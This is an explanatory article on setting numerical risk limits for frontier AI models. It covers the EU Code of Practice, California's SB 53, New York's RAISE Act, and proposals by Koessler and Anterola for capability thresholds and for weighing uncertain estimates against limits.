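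The usual reply to the critics is that numerical estimates aren't ready to replace verbal ones. SaferAI, which has done more than most to produce numerical estimates, largely agrees. It hopes its risk models will eventually help companies decide whether to release an AI model, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* recommends against using the risk models' exact figures for decisions yet. That advice is right because so few human experts contributed to the figures.

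A numerical limit would also leave a company room to choose whichever figure suits it. In the earlier example of nine experts, the median forecast was that AI would multiply the number of attacks by 1.5, while the mean was 6.9. If a company had promised not to release a model that more than doubled the number of attacks, it could keep its promise and still release the model only if it used the median. But the company could commit to the median or the mean before it saw the forecasts, which is much easier than committing to a particular reading of "meaningful", and outsiders could check whether it had kept to its choice.

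SaferAI's own objection to worded thresholds is different, and it applies even though current figures are uncertain. If nobody estimates the risk, nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it or whether the reduction is enough. Even a rough calculation can expose this gap. Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative figure of about $68 billion a year for the damage from giving the public a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Safeguards that prevented 90% of this would still leave $6.8 billion, and they would have to prevent about 98.5% to bring it down to $1 billion. The $68 billion figure is far too uncertain to base a release decision on, but a company that considers its safeguards sufficient should be able to explain roughly what share of the harm it expects them to prevent, and on what evidence.

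## What do regulators ask for, and who sets the tolerable level of risk?

A company that follows the European Union's Code of Practice has to explain to a regulator why it considers the risk from its most capable AI models acceptable. It doesn't have to give a probability of harm, and the Code doesn't specify what probability would be too high.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale dangers that only the most advanced models create. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Companies may choose another, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing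 them a year later, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. The independent experts who led the Code's drafting assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

### What the EU's Code requires

For each systemic risk, a company must develop scenarios, test the model, build a risk model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. Its methods must be at least "state-of-the-art". The estimate can be in words. The European Commission gives three examples of acceptable formats: a rating such as "moderate", a position in a grid such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Only the last format would let the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, compare two estimates properly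 or check one against later data.

As long as the Code explicitly accepts verbal ratings, it is hard to argue that its requirement for state-of-the-art methods will make numbers compulsory once numerical methods improve. But the drafters recommended reviewing the text regularly, for instance every two years, and a review could remove the verbal option.

The release decision depends mainly on risk tiers, which the company must define by what a model can do and may also define by risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must explain how using them keeps the risk acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement that companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of deciding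 at their discretion around the time of release. This makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards, but a company can still choose lenient tiers.

The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment. The margin should take into account tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, later improvements to the model, safeguards that attackers get around, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. Suppose outside teams have typically got scores one and a half times as high as those from a company's own testers. If the company's tier begins at a score of 60%, it should then act when its own testers measure 40%.

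Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. The report must include the company's risk modelling results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also compare the level of risk when safeguards are in place to the level when testers have brought out the model's full ability. That comparison should show roughly how much harm the safeguards prevent, though the Code also allows companies to make it in words. OpenAI and Anthropic have not quantified how much harm their safeguards prevent in their published accounts.

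Companies must also estimate when they will first have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the AI Office could later compare either with what happened. Checking such material takes skilled staff, and the drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations outside Europe as well.

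### What the American state laws add

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anterola and colleagues report that both laws require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which the laws define by the amount of harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage. Under SB 53, this harm must come from a single incident.

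These figures define how severe an event must be, but they don't set a limit on how likely it may be. One company might estimate the annual chance of such an event at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, and neither could tell from these figures whether its safeguards were sufficient. SB 53 leaves that judgement to each company's own safety framework and, as Anterola and colleagues point out, penalises a company only for failing to follow that framework. Precise promises therefore expose a company to more legal risk than vague ones.

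As passed in 2025, SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit. The EU's Code goes further by normally requiring companies to give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Other dangerous industries do have numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For risks in between, many industries apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, which requires a company to keep reducing the risk until the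 cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

In 2024, Koessler and her co-authors proposed a cautious way to introduce such limits into AI. A regulator, or a company if no regulator does so, would first set a limit on risk. Researchers would then use risk models to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back within the limit. That capability level would become the capability threshold, and the company would test each new model against it.

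Suppose the limit for one type of cyberattack is $100 million of added damage a year, and a risk model gives these estimates for AI without safeguards:

| Hardest task the AI can reliably do | Estimated added damage per year | If the true damage is twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour task | $40 million | $80 million |
| Four-hour task | $90 million | $180 million |
| Ten-hour task | $250 million | $500 million |

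According to the estimates, AI can safely reach the four-hour level without safeguards. If the true damage is twice the estimate, the limit without safeguards should be the one-hour level. The threshold is only as reliable as the damage estimate, but researchers can make that estimate carefully and in advance, when no particular release depends on it.

Koessler and her co-authors want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds and release decisions, but not to determine either alone. A company whose model exceeded the risk limit might have to run more tests or notify its board or the regulator, rather than face an automatic ban. The board or the regulator could have a veto.

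Since 2024, researchers have made more progress on modelling risk than governments have on setting limits on it. Neither the EU's Code nor the harm definitions in the two state laws include a maximum probability of harm. Companies still base their thresholds mainly on capabilities. Anterola and colleagues cite a December 2025 count by METR, in which 9 of 12 published safety policies had capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no number.

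### What a limit has to specify

A risk limit such as 1 in 10,000 means little unless it defines which events it covers. If a company could divide one danger into ten and apply the full limit to each, it would be allowed ten times the risk. The US space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, the main dangers of a rocket launch. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them, which is close to the previous total of 90 in a million.

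The number of companies matters for the same reason. If 15 companies each released one model with an annual risk of 2 in 10,000, and the risks added up, the total annual risk would be 3 in 1,000.

The limit also needs to cover a set time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. An assessment covering only the first year after a model's release would leave out an attack in the third year.

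Regulators in other fields have rarely worked out an acceptable level of risk from first principles. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and those limits vary widely. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable at an annual probability of 1 in 10,000. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit for such an accident at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A regulator that copied a limit for AI would therefore still have to choose between very different ones.

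Some regulators also set stricter limits on large accidents than the expected number of deaths alone would justify. The Dutch nuclear limit on annual probability is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold, so the expected number of deaths at the limit falls by a factor of ten.

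### Putting companies' thresholds on a common footing

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every company, together with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds of their own. For misuse, the procedure has four main steps:

1. Compare the wording of companies' thresholds and identify the harm they have in common.
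2. Estimate how much expected harm AI adds through each type of attack.
3. Adjust the total for how the company releases the model, since vetted access should cause less harm than public access, and open weights may cause more.
4. Choose a measurable trigger for extra safeguards, and list the evidence an auditor would need.

For cyberattacks, they judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. Anthropic dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. That April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack more often than GPT-5.5, but it crossed no cyber threshold because Anthropic had none. Anthropic still did not give the public a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards, so a company can take precautions without having a threshold.

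Both models would have triggered extra safeguards under the proposed standard. It requires them when testers can distinguish a model's rate of complete attacks from zero, using a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

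The number of attempts therefore largely determines how strict the rule is. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time would trigger safeguards in 40% of tests with ten attempts, but in over 99% of tests with 100. A rule requiring a lower end above 5% would be harder to meet. Mythos Preview, at 26%, would meet it, but GPT-5.5, at about 3%, would not. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because they would have to justify any other figure, but under their rule they have to justify the number of attempts instead.

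They also apply the idea of a common standard to a danger other than misuse, the automation of AI research. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's to twice the expected rate for a year. If "several months" means three, the extra progress is the same:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months.

They therefore propose a common threshold of five times the usual rate for at least three months. On a combined index of benchmarks, progress from a model released four and a half months earlier to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the usual rate, below the threshold. But the companies' thresholds are not really interchangeable, because a whole year of progress at 2.7 times the usual rate would easily exceed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling without reaching the common one.

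The dollar estimates have more serious problems. Anterola and colleagues compare added damage over a year with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, which applies to a single incident. A million frauds of $1,000 each would total $1 billion, but none would come near that threshold. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough guide to scale. Their figures for how much restricted access reduces harm are also assumptions. Better figures would require audits of, for example, how often identity checks accept the wrong person.

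For biological attacks, they could only describe what a trigger might look like. The trigger would be met if the 90th percentile of simulated results showed, for instance, a doubling of attackers' chance of success, mainly at the practical steps that now hold attackers back. A 10% chance of a doubling would therefore be enough. The estimates needed to apply this rule don't exist yet.

There is also no public body that can currently demand the necessary audits and punish a company for failing to meet a common standard. Anterola and colleagues think the EU's Code or a successor to SB 53 could eventually provide a way to do this.

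### When an uncertain estimate meets a limit

Even a regulator with a clear limit and the power to enforce it would have to decide which part of an uncertain estimate to compare with the limit. Suppose the limit is an annual probability of 2 in 10,000 that a model leads to a certain catastrophe. A company's estimate for its new model has a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and follows a lognormal distribution. The median is then 1 in 10,000, a factor of ten from each end of the range. The mean is higher because of the long tail of high values:

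| Figure compared with the limit | Annual probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Mean | About 2.7 in 10,000 | No |
| Upper end of the 90% range | 10 in 10,000 | No |

The same estimate implies a 31% chance that the true probability is above the limit. Unless the regulator has specified which figure must meet the limit, the company can use the median.

If the catastrophe would kill a million people, using the median gives 100 expected deaths a year, while using the mean gives about 270. The mean is the right figure for expected deaths if the estimate describes the uncertainty correctly, but it depends on how wide the range is. If the company's experts kept the same median but narrowed the range to a factor of six in each direction, the mean would fall to 1.8 in 10,000 and the model would pass. Better evidence could justify the narrower range, but overconfidence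 could also produce it. A rule based on the upper end of the range would reward overconfidence even more.

Using the median removes this incentive but ignores how bad the worst plausible values are. A sensible compromise would be to compare the mean with the limit, test whether the experts' ranges are usually wide enough, and require further investigation if the upper end of a range is far above the limit. In this example, the company would have to add safeguards because the mean is above the limit, and run more tests because the upper end is five times the limit.

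### Who should choose, and how benefits enter

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limit, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Much of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the decision to release. The same argument applies to choosing between the median and the mean, since in this example that choice changes the result by a factor of 2.7. Whoever sets the limit should make both choices before seeing the company's estimate.

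Regulators would still depend on companies for much of the estimate, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them. Governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and her co-authors warn that regulators may have to make their own estimates, because companies have an incentive to produce low ones.

Benefits can justify a higher limit on risk. Koessler and her co-authors would consider them when setting the limit, but apparently not when checking whether a particular model meets it. Otherwise, a company could argue that each new model was useful enough to deserve an exception.

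Benefits are hard to measure. International shipping regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should accompany a given risk of death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue could leave out much of the value of scientific advances. It also includes sales that one company merely takes from another.

Suppose a regulator nevertheless estimates that the model in the example would bring benefits of $2 billion a year. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is $1 billion a year using the median and about $2.7 billion using the mean, so the release looks worthwhile if the regulator uses the median but not if it uses the mean.

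However, the company can also release the model with safeguards. If these would prevent 90% of the expected harm, they would prevent $900 million of it a year using the median and about $2.4 billion using the mean. They would be worth adding in either case if they reduced the benefits by $200 million.
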